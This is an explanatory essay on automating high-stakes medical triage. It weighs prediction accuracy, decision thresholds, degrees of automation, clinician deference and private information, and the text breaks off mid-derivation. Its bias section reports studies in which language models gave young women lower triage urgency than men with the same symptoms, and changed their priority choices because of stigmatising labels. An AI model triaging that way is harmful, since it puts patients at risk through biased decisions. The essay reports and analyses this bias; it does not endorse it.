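# Reasons to keep human decision-makers in high-stakes medical triage when algorithms predict better

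## What does triage decide, and what would automating it change?

Triage means sorting patients by urgency or expected benefit to decide whom staff will see, admit or treat first. Hospitals need it whenever they have too few beds, staff or equipment for the patients arriving, which happens most days in an emergency department. According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), US emergency departments received more than 143 million visits in 2018.

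Nurses and doctors have long made triage decisions with the help of flowcharts and simple scores. Software can now predict many outcomes, such as death or a need for intensive care, often at least as well as clinicians do. That suggests letting the software decide. Anyone who disagrees has to show either that the prediction leaves something out or that a hospital owes its patients more than a good prediction.

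### Three triage decisions

Most US emergency departments sort new arrivals with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level flowchart. The share is 94% according to the ESI handbook and over 70% according to Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*. A triage nurse first asks whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing. If so, the patient is level 1. If not, the nurse asks whether the situation is high-risk, whether the patient has become confused, and whether the patient is in severe pain or distress. If any of these is true, the patient is level 2.

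For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many types of resource the visit will use. None means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more mean level 3. A blood test and a chest X-ray count as two, while a repeat prescription doesn't count. Abnormal vital signs may then move the patient to a more urgent level. The handbook calls this process an algorithm, but it takes an experienced nurse to run it, and the handbook describes the resulting level as a "summative clinical judgment". The levels determine a queue, and nearly everyone in it will see a doctor eventually, so what is at stake is how long each patient waits.

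The second decision is whether to admit a patient with gastrointestinal bleeding or send the patient home. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) explain in *Auditing for Human Expertise* that the cause is often unclear from the bedside, and that the definitive test, a camera passed into the gut, is invasive and expensive. Physicians therefore use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine recorded facts (two blood tests, blood pressure, pulse, sex, heart failure, liver disease, fainting, and black stools) into a number from 0 to 23. US and international guidelines suggest that patients scoring 0 or 1 can safely go home. In this decision, the physician compares each patient with a standard and, at least officially, not with other patients.

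The third decision is who gets treatment when there is not enough for everyone. A donated liver can go to only one person on the list, and ventilators can run short in a severe epidemic. US transplant policy requires a ranked list of eligible recipients for each organ, called a match run, based on medical urgency, distance and other factors, according to *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* in Becker's Hospital Review. Segal notes in *Can algorithms make the rationing of care more equitable and just?* that liver allocation puts the sickest first, using a score for the risk of death within three months, whereas kidney allocation favours those who have waited longest.

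### From a forecast to a decision

Each of these decisions includes a prediction about what will happen to the patient. That prediction is easy to confuse with the decision itself, which is about what the staff will do in response.

A hypothetical 50-year-old woman arrives at hospital after passing black stools. Her pulse is 104. Her blood tests and blood pressure are normal, she has not fainted, and her heart and liver are healthy. The black stools and the fast pulse each add one point, so her Glasgow-Blatchford score is 2. A hospital that discharges patients with scores of 0 or 1 will admit her, while one that discharges at 2 or below will send her home. Her condition and forecast are the same at both hospitals, but their thresholds differ. A threshold is the score above which a rule admits, escalates or prioritises a patient.

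Both thresholds have defenders. The meta-analysis *Pre-Endoscopic Scores Predicting Low-Risk Patients with Upper Gastrointestinal Bleeding* found that a threshold of 2 also identified low-risk patients very accurately. It would let about 30.5% of patients go home, compared with 19–24% at the usual threshold, with a small added risk of misclassification. The reviewers think this trade-off may be very reasonable where resources are limited, but a better forecast of the woman's bleeding would not show whether her hospital is short of resources.

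The trade can be written down. Let $p$ be the chance that a patient will have the bad outcome, $M$ the harm of sending home someone who has it, and $C$ the cost of admitting someone who does not. If those are the only things that matter, admission is worthwhile when $pM > (1-p)C$, which is the same as

$$p > \frac{C}{C+M}.$$

If a missed bleed is 19 times as bad as a needless admission, the hospital should admit anyone whose risk exceeds 5%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. An algorithm can estimate the risk, $p$, but somebody still has to decide how bad a missed bleed ($M$) and a needless admission ($C$) are. Any threshold implies a ratio between the two, even if nobody discussed it.

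The emergency nurses' handbook requires the same separation in the waiting room. It reports that nurses in crowded departments have tended to assign levels according to how many beds are free, and that colleagues sometimes press them to downgrade a patient. The handbook treats both as mistakes. The level should reflect the patient's risk, and the bed shortage should be considered afterwards, when someone decides who gets the next bed.

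The gap between prediction and decision is even wider in organ allocation. A perfect forecast of who will die within three months does not settle whether a liver should go to the person closest to death or the person who would gain most from it. Segal, who favours using algorithms for rationing, accepts this and takes no position on which rule is fairest. Segal claims only that software could apply a chosen rule more consistently than clinicians do.

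### Counting the errors

Suppose ten patients arrive with bleeding. Four, with scores of 12, 9, 6 and 2, will have a bad outcome. The other six, with scores of 7, 4, 3, 1, 1 and 0, will be fine. The table compares two rules for deciding which of the ten to admit.

| | Admit above 1 | Admit above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients admitted | 7 | 4 |
| Sensitivity | 4 of 4 (100%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Specificity | 3 of 6 (50%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
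| Correct decisions (accuracy) | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Among patients who will have the bad outcome, sensitivity is the share the rule flags. Among patients who will not, specificity is the share it does not flag. Under the stricter rule, the patient who scores 2 goes home and bleeds. This is under-triage, which means rating a patient as less urgent than their condition warrants. The patient who scores 7 takes a bed without needing it, which is over-triage.

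Another common measure, the AUC (area under the curve), does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the score ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not. Four patients in one of these groups and six in the other make 24 pairs. The scores rank 20 of those pairs correctly, so the AUC is 20/24, or about 0.83. Random ranking would give 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking would give 1. The AUC is the same for both columns of the table because they use the same scores.

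The stricter rule makes more correct decisions, but it is the one that sends a bleeding patient home. Alur and colleagues found the same trade-off in the records of 3,617 patients at three US hospitals, where moving the admission threshold from above 1 to above 7 raised accuracy from 60% to 79% but cut sensitivity from 98% to 73%. An emergency department would be very unlikely to adopt the more accurate rule. A high AUC does not help with choosing between the rules. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies and concluded that a good AUC does not establish that a model is superior at the thresholds that matter clinically, or that patients end up better off.

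A score's accuracy also depends on which outcome it is predicting. In *Comparative performance of pre- and post-endoscopic risk scores for outcome prediction*, Oner, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) applied six bleeding scores to 347 patients. The Glasgow-Blatchford score had an AUC of 0.78 for predicting a transfusion but only 0.61 for predicting death within 30 days, which a different score predicted best. Endoscopy had confirmed a source of bleeding in all these patients, so the exact values may not apply to everyone who arrives at triage.

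Defining an error on a five-level scale takes some work. Sax and colleagues judged each level by what happened later in the visit. A level 3 patient who went on to need a critical intervention counted as under-triage, and a level 2 or 3 patient who used fewer than two resources counted as over-triage. Across 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian hospitals, they estimated under-triage at 3.3% and over-triage at 28.9%. Under-triage was a small share of all visits, but sensitivity among critically ill patients was 66%, so triage missed about a third of them. This is a harsh standard for nurses, though, because it relies on needs that became known only afterwards, including some that perhaps nobody could have foreseen on arrival.

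### Degrees of automation

Software can take over more or less of a triage decision. With the least automation, it shows the physician a risk score and the physician decides. With more, the software decides unless someone overrides it, and with full automation it decides alone.

The American Medical Association (AMA) makes finer distinctions for the codes US doctors use in billing. *CPT Appendix S*, which an editorial panel revised in May 2026, classes software that produces a risk score as "augmentative". Software that draws its own conclusions is "autonomous", at one of three levels. At Level I, it recommends a diagnosis or action, which a clinician accepts or rejects. At Level II, it must leave a reasonable opportunity to stop the action before it happens. At Level III, it starts the action itself and continues until a clinician steps in. The word "autonomous" can mislead, because Level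 I software only advises, in the plainer terms used above. Even at Level III, the AMA assumes a physician will review the software's performance over time.

Organ allocation shows what overriding involves. According to HRSA (2025), the US agency that oversees the transplant system, the order of the match run stands by default, but a transplant programme may turn down an organ for its patient if it documents its reasons. Organ procurement organisations also sometimes depart from the list themselves. In *Evolution of out-of-sequence liver allocation, 2019-2024*, Henson, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe this as a way to place an organ quickly in exceptional cases. It has become less exceptional, and Becker's Hospital Review reports that organisations skipped waiting patients in 19% of deceased-donor transplants in 2024. Most of these departures break allocation policy, and the skipped patients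 lose an organ for which they had matched, according to HRSA's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)*. The power to override is therefore not purely a safeguard, because when the resource is scarce, an exception for one patient takes from another.

Software already makes some skin cancer triage decisions without a clinician. DERM classifies photographs of skin lesions in patients whom a general practitioner has referred for suspected cancer. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), an assessment by the body that advises England's health service on treatments, allows the use of DERM for three years while evidence accumulates. If DERM labels a lesion benign, the patient leaves the urgent cancer pathway, and in the automated mode no clinician checks the result first. If it labels the lesion cancerous or pre-cancerous, a dermatologist reviews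 the case. The automated mode therefore removes clinical review only from benign results, where a mistake means a missed cancer.

The degree of automation can vary between patients at the same clinic. In its response, *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, NHS England suggests that clinics consider starting with a second reading by a clinician and drop it once they have confidence in their own arrangements. For patients with black or brown skin, on whom there is less evidence, it wants the second reading to stay for the full three years. It also asks clinics to obtain consent before using DERM.

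Software can also decide only the cases it can classify with enough confidence. In *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, Bontrup (2026) tested 16 models that assign a probability to each triage category, for use in apps where people enter their symptoms. With a 5% margin of error, the best could settle whether the case was an emergency for about half of users. The other half would continue answering questions.

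### Two kinds of reason for keeping a person

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something, as distinct from an explanation of why people do it. If a hospital keeps nurses at the triage desk because its software contract fell through, that explains the arrangement but doesn't support it. Normative reasons can also be outweighed, so there can be a reason to keep a human decision-maker even if there is a stronger reason not to.

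Some of these reasons are about results. The lay members of NICE's committee worried that people might not trust a verdict of "not cancer" from software alone and would go back to their general practitioner. If enough of them did, the extra GP appointments would offset the time DERM saves in dermatology. People who distrust a system may also avoid it, and then they don't benefit from its accuracy. Someone who cared only about patients' health and the use of resources could accept reasons like these. Clinics can also check them, for instance by counting how many patients come back. The reasons could stop applying if people came to trust the software, and clinical experts told the committee that education and clear communication would help to build that trust.

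Other reasons do not depend on results in this way. Suppose a man waits four hours while others go ahead of him, and his daughter asks why. Many people think she deserves an answer from a person who made the decision and will stand by it. If they are right, she deserves that answer even if the man did no worse than he would have done under a nurse's judgement, the software saves more patients overall, and surveys show that patients are content. But if keeping a nurse in charge leads to more deaths, defenders of this reason, unlike defenders of the first sort, have to say how many deaths they would accept for the sake of that answer.

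One way to test whether a reason depends on results is to suppose that the human and the automated system produce exactly the same results, including recoveries, return visits and people who stay away, and see whether the reason still holds. Some familiar terms, such as accountability, cover both kinds of reason. Accountability may matter because people who must answer for their decisions take more care, which is a claim about results, or because the patient is entitled to an answer whatever the results. An argument that switches between these two meanings can look stronger than it is.

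Reasons of the second sort do not always favour the human either. Segal observes that doctors find it hard to tell a patient face to face that someone else is getting the care, and that most people never find out that rationing has affected them. Segal considers this silence disrespectful. On this view, using software with published rules and a set appeals procedure would be more respectful to patients who are denied care than having a clinician tactfully say nothing.

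In *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare*, Lim, Siddiqui and colleagues (2026) found 33 relevant papers, which often discussed accountability and trust, but mostly superficially. The papers neglected urgency, which might justify looser standards for using AI, and high stakes, which might justify stricter ones. The three triage decisions differ in urgency. A nurse at the door may have a minute or two for each patient, while a place on a transplant list can stand for months. Requiring someone to discuss the decision with the patient beforehand is realistic for the list but often not at the door. The daughter's demand for an answer is easier to meet, since the answer can come afterwards.

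## What is the case for letting the more accurate predictor decide?

The case for handing triage over to software starts with the patients whom human triage misses. In the Californian hospitals that Sax and colleagues studied, triage failed to flag about a third of critically ill patients. If a model would have caught some of them, leaving the decision with a nurse also harms patients, though nobody can say which ones.

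The argument has four premises:

1. Triage should aim at the best outcomes for patients.
2. An algorithm predicts the relevant outcome better than the clinician who would otherwise decide.
3. Acting on the better prediction gives patients better outcomes.
4. No other value outweighs that gain.

Anyone who accepts all four premises of the accuracy argument should let the algorithm decide. The fourth premise is more modest than it looks. A hospital may well owe an explanation to the daughter whose father waited four hours, and the premise allows for that. It requires only that such obligations matter less than the patients whom better predictions would save.

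Whether an algorithm predicts better depends on whom it is compared with. *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans* (Mainz, Munch and Bjerring, 2023) uses the best clinician who is reasonably available, often whoever the system would replace. That standard seems right for triage, because having a superb nurse on three of the week's 21 shifts is no reason to reject a model for the other 18.

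Software would also be more consistent, because a fixed formula gives the same score whenever it receives the same facts. The ESI "relies heavily on operator intuition", according to ACEP Now's *data driven approach yields new approach for emergency department triage* (2023), and this brings a risk of bias and unwanted variation. A patient with chest pain may get level 2 from one nurse and level 3 from the nurse on the next shift. But if the formula is wrong about some kind of patient, it will be wrong about all of them, whereas a varied staff would get some of them right.

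Researchers can test software for bias by entering the same patient's details twice, with one word different, and checking whether the answer changes. This is much harder to do with a nurse, who would recognise the patient the second time.

### Clinical versus statistical prediction

The evidence that formulas predict better than experts is older than modern computing. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts with formulas, using the same information, on questions such as whether a parolee would stay out of jail. In every study the formula did at least as well as the experts, even though many of the formulas were far from the best possible.

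Later reviewers included studies in which the experts had information the formula lacked, such as an interview, as they might in practice, and still found no advantage for the experts. Dawes, Faust and Meehl reached a similar conclusion in 1989 from a much larger set of studies. In a new preface written in 1996, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl cited a meta-analysis of 136 studies by Grove and colleagues, which was not published until 2000. No more than 5% of the studies favoured the clinician. Many of the others may have been ties, but a tie still favours automation if the formula is cheaper or faster.

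Algorithms may predict better partly because people combine information inconsistently. Dawes and Corrigan showed in 1974 that linear formulas could do well even with improvised or randomly chosen weights, as long as each factor counted in the right direction. This suggests that experts often know which facts matter but go wrong when combining them, giving a fast pulse great weight in one patient and little in the next.

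These studies create a presumption in favour of the algorithm in triage, but I wouldn't claim more from them alone.

Few of them concern a nurse who has a minute or two with a patient and can watch the patient breathe. Direct comparisons in emergency departments are stronger evidence.

### Predicting who is critically ill

Ashour and El-Banna reviewed 27 studies and pooled the four that were similar enough. The models in those four studies predicted which adults in an emergency department would need critical care or deteriorate, and their pooled AUC was 0.874. Conventional triage in the same studies had AUCs between 0.740 and 0.797. The models' lead ranged from 0.065 to 0.120, which means that if each pair has one patient who had the outcome and one who didn't, the models ranked roughly 7 to 12 more of every 100 pairs correctly.

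The size of the lead is uncertain. The four studies differed a great deal, and the reviewers estimate that a model in a new setting could have an AUC anywhere from 0.803 to 0.922. The bottom of that range is barely above the best result for conventional triage. The reviewers also judged the risk of bias in 14 prediction-model studies to be high in six, unclear in seven and low in only one.

Calibration was a common weakness. A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 10% risk, about 10% have the outcome. If a model's estimates were twice every patient's true risk, its AUC would be unaffected, because AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients. But a hospital that used those estimates to admit everyone above 5% would admit everyone whose true risk was above 2.5%.

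The comparison is also a little unfair to nurses. When they assign ESI levels 3 to 5, they are estimating resource use rather than forecasting critical illness, so a model built to forecast critical illness has an advantage.

A study at seven Mount Sinai hospitals avoids some of this problem because it compared a model's forecasts of admission with the assessments of more than 500 triage nurses across nearly 50,000 visits. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*, the model predicted admissions accurately by itself, and adding the nurses' predictions brought no significant improvement. This looks much like Meehl's result, though admission depends partly on doctors' decisions and not only on how ill the patient is.

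Ashour and El-Banna modelled how better ranking might affect patients across 10,000 emergency visits. They projected 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms. For a department with 80,000 visits a year, that means 96 to 304 fewer missed cases and 360 to 960 more false alarms. Even on the least favourable pairing of those figures, the department would accept ten false alarms for each additional critical illness it caught. That trade is worthwhile if a missed case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, as in the earlier bleeding example.

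Nobody has observed these savings, however. The projections depend on assumptions about how common critical illness is and where a hospital sets its threshold. A missed case at triage also doesn't necessarily lead to a death, since staff may notice the patient's condition an hour later.

### A model in use

A hospital has to act on better predictions to show whether they lead to better outcomes. The most detailed evidence on this comes from three US emergency departments that introduced a triage model at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. Taylor and colleagues compared the 180 days before its introduction with the 180 days after. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool and uses the same data to estimate its financial effects.

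The model uses the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, active medical problems and means of arrival to estimate three risks: critical care or death in hospital, emergency surgery, and admission. If either of the first two risks is high enough, it recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on the chance of admission. The nurse sees the recommendation and a short explanation within seconds, and can choose a different level.

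After the departments introduced the tool, nurses placed 35.4% of patients in the two least urgent levels, up from 23.9%, and the share in level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. Many level 4 and 5 patients can go to a fast-track area, so this change can shorten queues. The median stay fell from 311 minutes to 292, and the researchers attribute about 16 of those 19 minutes to the tool after adjusting for other factors. The departments also handled 9.6% more visits.

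The number of patients in levels 1 and 2 was about 22,700 in each period. So the tool seems to have worked mainly by moving patients out of the crowded middle level, and the figures do not show that it saved lives by finding more critically ill people. It might have moved similar numbers of patients into and out of the urgent levels, which would not show up in the totals.

Shorter stays are a real benefit, since crowding harms patients. But the study had no control group, and the pandemic was changing who came to hospital while it ran. Ashour and El-Banna rated another multisite before-and-after study of AI triage at serious risk of bias for much the same reason. Some of Levin's co-authors list company affiliations, including Danaher Diagnostics and Radiometer. More importantly for the accuracy argument, the nurses kept the final decision, so the results support giving nurses a model but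 provide little evidence about what would happen if the model replaced them.

Evidence of direct clinical benefit is scarcer still. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* covered 14 studies. None was a prospective or randomised trial, and none showed that the models had reduced deaths. Its authors reasonably interpret this as a sign that the field is young, but the accuracy argument still needs evidence that patients do better, and a lack of evidence against the models is not enough.

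### Language models at the triage desk

The models described so far mostly work from a fixed list of recorded facts. A language model can also read a nurse's notes or follow a conversation, which might give it some of the information those models lack.

An early test looked promising. Berthold (2024), in *Emergency Department Packed to the Gills?*, reports that researchers at UC San Francisco used the records of 251,000 emergency visits to present a general-purpose language model with pairs of patients. According to Healthcare Dive, the model picked the more urgent patient in 89% of pairs, about as often as a physician did on a smaller set. However, *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) objects that a paired-patient test of this kind relied on notes that clinicians wrote after triage. A triage nurse does not have those notes, which may already reflect what the doctors discovered.

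*From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026), the published version of that paper, still gives a reason to prefer language models. They performed better than conventional machine learning when data were missing or when patients differed from those in the training data, both of which are common in emergency departments.

High scores can also partly reflect the choice of cases. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six language models classified 50 written cases with 89.11% overall accuracy. Half the cases needed immediate emergency care, so a rule that sent everyone to the emergency department would have scored 50%. The models were generally good at recognising emergencies and more often confused patients who needed a routine appointment with those who could stay at home.

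Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, came closer to the real task by showing six language models a conversation between a nurse and a patient one part at a time and asking for an ESI level at five points. They measured agreement with the correct level using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. This measure counts an error of two levels four times as much as an error of one.

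The best model scored 0.295, while three expert clinicians scored between 0.887 and 0.929 on the same conversations. The models did much better with completed records. In the conversations, they settled on the patient's first complaint and failed to make proper use of what came later. A language model wrote most of the 475 conversations and clinicians wrote only 50, so the exact gap may not hold for real patients. Still, the gap is large, and a strong result on completed records is poor evidence that a language model could run a triage desk.

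### Bias in models and in people

An experimenter can learn a lot about a model by testing it for bias. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three models the same symptoms (a persistent headache, blurred vision, visual disturbances and morning nausea) and changed only the patient's stated age and sex. The models sent young women to the emergency department far less often than men of the same age.

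| Model | Young women referred | Men of the same age referred |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 23.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.7% | 66.7% |

Wong traces the difference to the diagnosis. The models tended to diagnose young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a build-up of pressure around the brain that mostly affects women of childbearing age. For men, they still listed a tumour or other mass as a possibility. They rated the symptoms as similarly severe in both sexes, but referred the women to an outpatient appointment. A patient's place in the queue should sometimes depend on a less likely diagnosis, but the models relied on a real statistical pattern and so treated the women's symptoms as less urgent.

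UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes another test, which used real outcomes. Jarrett and colleagues took records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and paired patients who seemed equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later got worse. They then asked three open-source language models whom to treat first. Given neutral clinical information, all three models picked the patient who later got worse at rates well above chance.

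The researchers then added one detail at a time to the record of the patient who would deteriorate, making 221,556 comparisons across 18 kinds of detail (Alexander, 2026, *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*). Describing the patient as a frequent visitor switched the models' choice to the wrong patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Stigmatising phrases were 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more harmful than neutral versions of the same idea. Race, language and insurance status had no consistent harmful effect.

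People have similar biases. Ashour and El-Banna cite studies in which triage urgency differed by patients' race, ethnicity, sex and primary language, and UT Southwestern notes that staff also give lower priority to patients they label "frequent flyers". Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intolerance* that clinicians often put stigmatising language into their notes without meaning to, and that such language is known to skew the decisions of colleagues who read it. There are no nurses' choices on the same altered records to compare with the models' 9.4%, so these studies do not show whether people or models are less biased.

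A defender of automation can reply that a hospital can do more about a bias it finds in a model than about one it finds in a nurse. The tool that Levin and colleagues describe never receives a nurse's description of a patient as a frequent visitor, so that description cannot affect its output. It's harder to make a nurse forget such a description. But the omitted information sometimes matters. A psychiatric history may be irrelevant to a patient's chest pain and highly relevant to an overdose.

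Audits can also miss bias. An audit of Wong's three models that averaged over all ages would understate the difference between men and women, because that difference disappeared at 65. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) tested 32 patient characteristics that can stand in for social or economic background, and found discriminatory behaviour through them as well. Removing race or sex from the record would leave these characteristics in place.

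Bias can also be harder to detect when a hospital uses several models together. SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) describes an experiment in which Wang, Wang and Yang assembled 20 teams from five open-weight language models and four ways of organising their discussion. Adding the word "Black" to otherwise identical cases shifted the teams' decisions towards greater urgency in 57 of 60 runs and made no difference in the other three. Teams could show this difference even when their members passed the usual checks on accuracy and group averages. Being able to test software for bias is a real advantage, but a hospital gets it only by testing the whole system it intends to use, on the comparisons that matter.

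### Deferring to the better predictor

Suppose a hospital has done all this and has good evidence that its model predicts better than its nurses. The philosophers Bishop and Trout argue that experts in this position should often defer to the model. They think experts making high-stakes judgements would often do better to ignore most of the evidence, and sometimes to hand their cases to "a simple formula that a smart 8-year-old could solve".

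That sounds extreme, but some arithmetic supports it. Take 1,000 patients, each of whom either needs urgent care or doesn't. The model is right about 800 and the nurse about 750, and they disagree about 150. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is right. Where they agree, they are right or wrong together, so the model's whole lead of 50 patients must come from the disagreements. It must therefore be right in 100 of those cases and the nurse in 50. More generally, if they disagree about a share $d$ of patients and the model is right in a share $q$ of those disagreements, then

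$$\text{model's accuracy} - \text{nurse's accuracy} = d(2q-1).$$

Whenever the model is more accurate overall, $q$, the probability that the model is right when it and the nurse disagree, is above one half. A nurse who overrode the model at every disagreement would lose its entire advantage in accuracy, however confident the nurse felt each time.

The nurse could justify overriding the model in two ways. First, if the nurse can tell which disagreements are among the 50 that he or she gets right, overriding only in those cases would beat both the nurse and the model alone. Alur and colleagues' data on gastrointestinal bleeding offer one test of whether clinicians can do that. Second, errors differ in seriousness. If the nurse's 50 correct calls all prevent missed emergencies and the model's 100 all prevent needless admissions, the nurse does far more good at the earlier ratio of 19 to 1. Deference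 makes sense only when the model is better on a measure that gives each kind of error its proper weight.

Many people would hesitate to defer to a model whose reasoning they cannot follow. Mainz and colleagues describe a continuing debate over whether AI should meet the same standard of transparency as people or a higher one. Those who put accuracy first can point out that medicine has long relied on treatments and judgements nobody could fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it did. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is about to collapse without being able to say why. If a hospital accepts the nurse's judgement because it has proved reliable, it seems odd to refuse a more reliable model for being opaque.

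This reply holds only where the model has been tested. A drug that works in one city will usually work in the next, but a triage model may not, because patients, equipment and record-keeping differ between hospitals. Explanations can then help staff notice that something is wrong, such as a high score that rests entirely on a faulty temperature reading. The tool that Levin and colleagues describe explains its scores with Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the facts that went into it. A nurse can see from these what moved the score but not whether the score is right, so hospitals still need to check the model against what later happened to local patients.

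### Accepting a less accurate model

Mainz and colleagues claim that speed and cost can sometimes give a hospital good reason to use a model that is less accurate than its clinicians, even for deadly diseases and even when no person checks the result.

Speed matters most when delay is very harmful and unnecessary treatment is not. One example is sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection. A model called Sepsis Watch can reportedly predict it a median of five hours before the clinical signs appear, and research suggests that each hour's delay in treatment raises the risk of death by roughly 8%. Treatment usually means antibiotics and fluids, which are considered very safe for the individual patient.

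They illustrate the point with 100 patients. Their text says all of them have sepsis, but false alarms are only possible if some do not have it, so the example works better with that change. The doctors classify 90 correctly, miss five cases and raise five false alarms. The five missed patients die, and so do ten whom the doctors diagnose correctly but too late. The model classifies only 80 correctly, with ten missed cases and ten false alarms, but it detects sepsis early enough to save everyone it correctly diagnoses. Even if all ten missed patients die, there are ten deaths with the model and 15 with the doctors.

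The example shows that counting correct answers can mislead, but it is less clear that it carries over to triage. An unnecessary course of antibiotics takes little from other patients, but a false escalation in a full department takes a bed from someone else. Giving the wrong person priority for a donated liver may lead to someone else's death. Triage exists because treatment is often scarce, and acting early helps most when treatment is plentiful.

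One argument for letting an algorithm decide is that a hospital can spend the money it saves on other patients. Mainz and colleagues cite a projection that automated screening for diabetic eye disease could save Singapore about $15 million a year by 2050 without any loss of accuracy. They think only some savings justify a cheaper method. If a cheaper and slightly worse test for stomach cancer paid for better treatment of broken ankles, many people would object to leaving a few patients with undetected cancer so that many others could benefit slightly. They think the case is much stronger when the money goes to people whose needs are at least as serious.

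Savings can also be hard to estimate. Levin and colleagues found that revenue rose by $15.4 million in the three departments after they introduced the triage tool. If most of a department's costs are fixed, as hospital managers assume, $12.6 million of that was extra operating margin. If every visit costs the same, as public policy analysts often assume, the extra margin was only $0.9 million. A higher margin helps patients only if the hospital spends the money on them.

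If these arguments succeed, they also leave open a case for human triage. A hospital that may accept less accuracy to save time or money cannot reject human triage merely because it is less accurate. It has to ask what patients would gain from human triage and whether that is worth the additional missed cases.

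## Can a less accurate clinician still add something?

A clinician who predicts less accurately than a model may still have private information, meaning facts about a patient that are not among the model's inputs. For example, a patient with black stools may tell the physician that she takes a blood thinner, which makes severe bleeding more likely. The Glasgow-Blatchford score does not include blood thinner use.

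If such information is useful, the clinician and the algorithm together could do better than either alone, which researchers call complementarity. A clinician's overall record doesn't show whether their judgment would add anything to the algorithm's predictions, so Alur and colleagues designed a test that checks this directly. They applied it to the 3,617 patients with gastrointestinal bleeding mentioned earlier.

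### Physicians against a nine-input score

The patients came to a single academic health system between 2014 and 2018, where an emergency physician either admitted each one or sent them home. The researchers treated an admission as a prediction that the patient would have an adverse outcome. They counted an outcome as adverse if the patient had urgent treatment in hospital to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or was sent home and returned with bleeding within 30 days. A purely diagnostic endoscopy did not count. About 42% of the patients had an adverse outcome.

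The table compares the physicians with rules that admit everyone whose Glasgow-Blatchford score is above some threshold.

| Who gets admitted | Share admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' choice | 86% | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.43 |
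| Score above 7 | 40% | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

The physicians are less accurate than every rule except the most cautious one. Admitting patients who score above 7 gets 24 more decisions right in every 100. Of 1,000 such patients, however, 420 will have an adverse outcome and 580 will not. The physicians send home about 4 of the 420 and needlessly admit about 441 of the 580, while the rule sends home about 113 and needlessly admits about 93. The rule therefore avoids 348 needless admissions but sends home 109 more patients who will have an adverse outcome.

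With $M$ as the harm of a missed patient and $C$ as the cost of a needless admission, the physicians do better whenever

$$109M > 348C, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{M}{C} > 3.2.$$

So anyone who thinks a missed bleed is worse than about three needless admissions should prefer the physicians, despite their much lower accuracy.

The score does much better with a threshold of 1, which guidelines support. That rule misses about 8 of the 420 patients and needlessly admits about 389 of the 580. It misses about 4 more patients than the physicians do and needlessly admits about 52 fewer, so the physicians do better only if a miss is worse than roughly 12 needless admissions. That condition holds at the earlier ratio of 19 to 1 but not at 10 to 1.

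Even that is more precise than the data allow. The sensitivities of 0.99 and 0.98 are rounded, so the true gap could be anywhere from almost zero to almost two percentage points, which means between no extra misses and about 8 per 1,000 patients. The break-even ratio could be as low as 5 or 6, or there might be no ratio at which the physicians do better. We can say from these figures that the physicians clearly beat the rule with the highest accuracy, but not whether they beat the rule in the guidelines.

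### Pairing identical patients

None of this shows whether the physicians know anything that the score leaves out. They might simply be using the same nine facts and admitting almost everyone to be safe. To separate these possibilities, Alur and colleagues start from a simple model of an outcome:

$$Y = X + U + \varepsilon_1.$$

$Y$ is how badly the patient does, $X$ is what the algorithm receives, $U$ is what only the expert can see, and $\varepsilon_1$ is luck. The algorithm can do no better than predict $X$. The expert sees both $X$ and $U$ but uses them crudely, noticing only whether each is above or below average, and is also inconsistent from case to case:

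$$\hat{Y} = \text{sign}(X) + \text{sign}(U) + \varepsilon_2.$$

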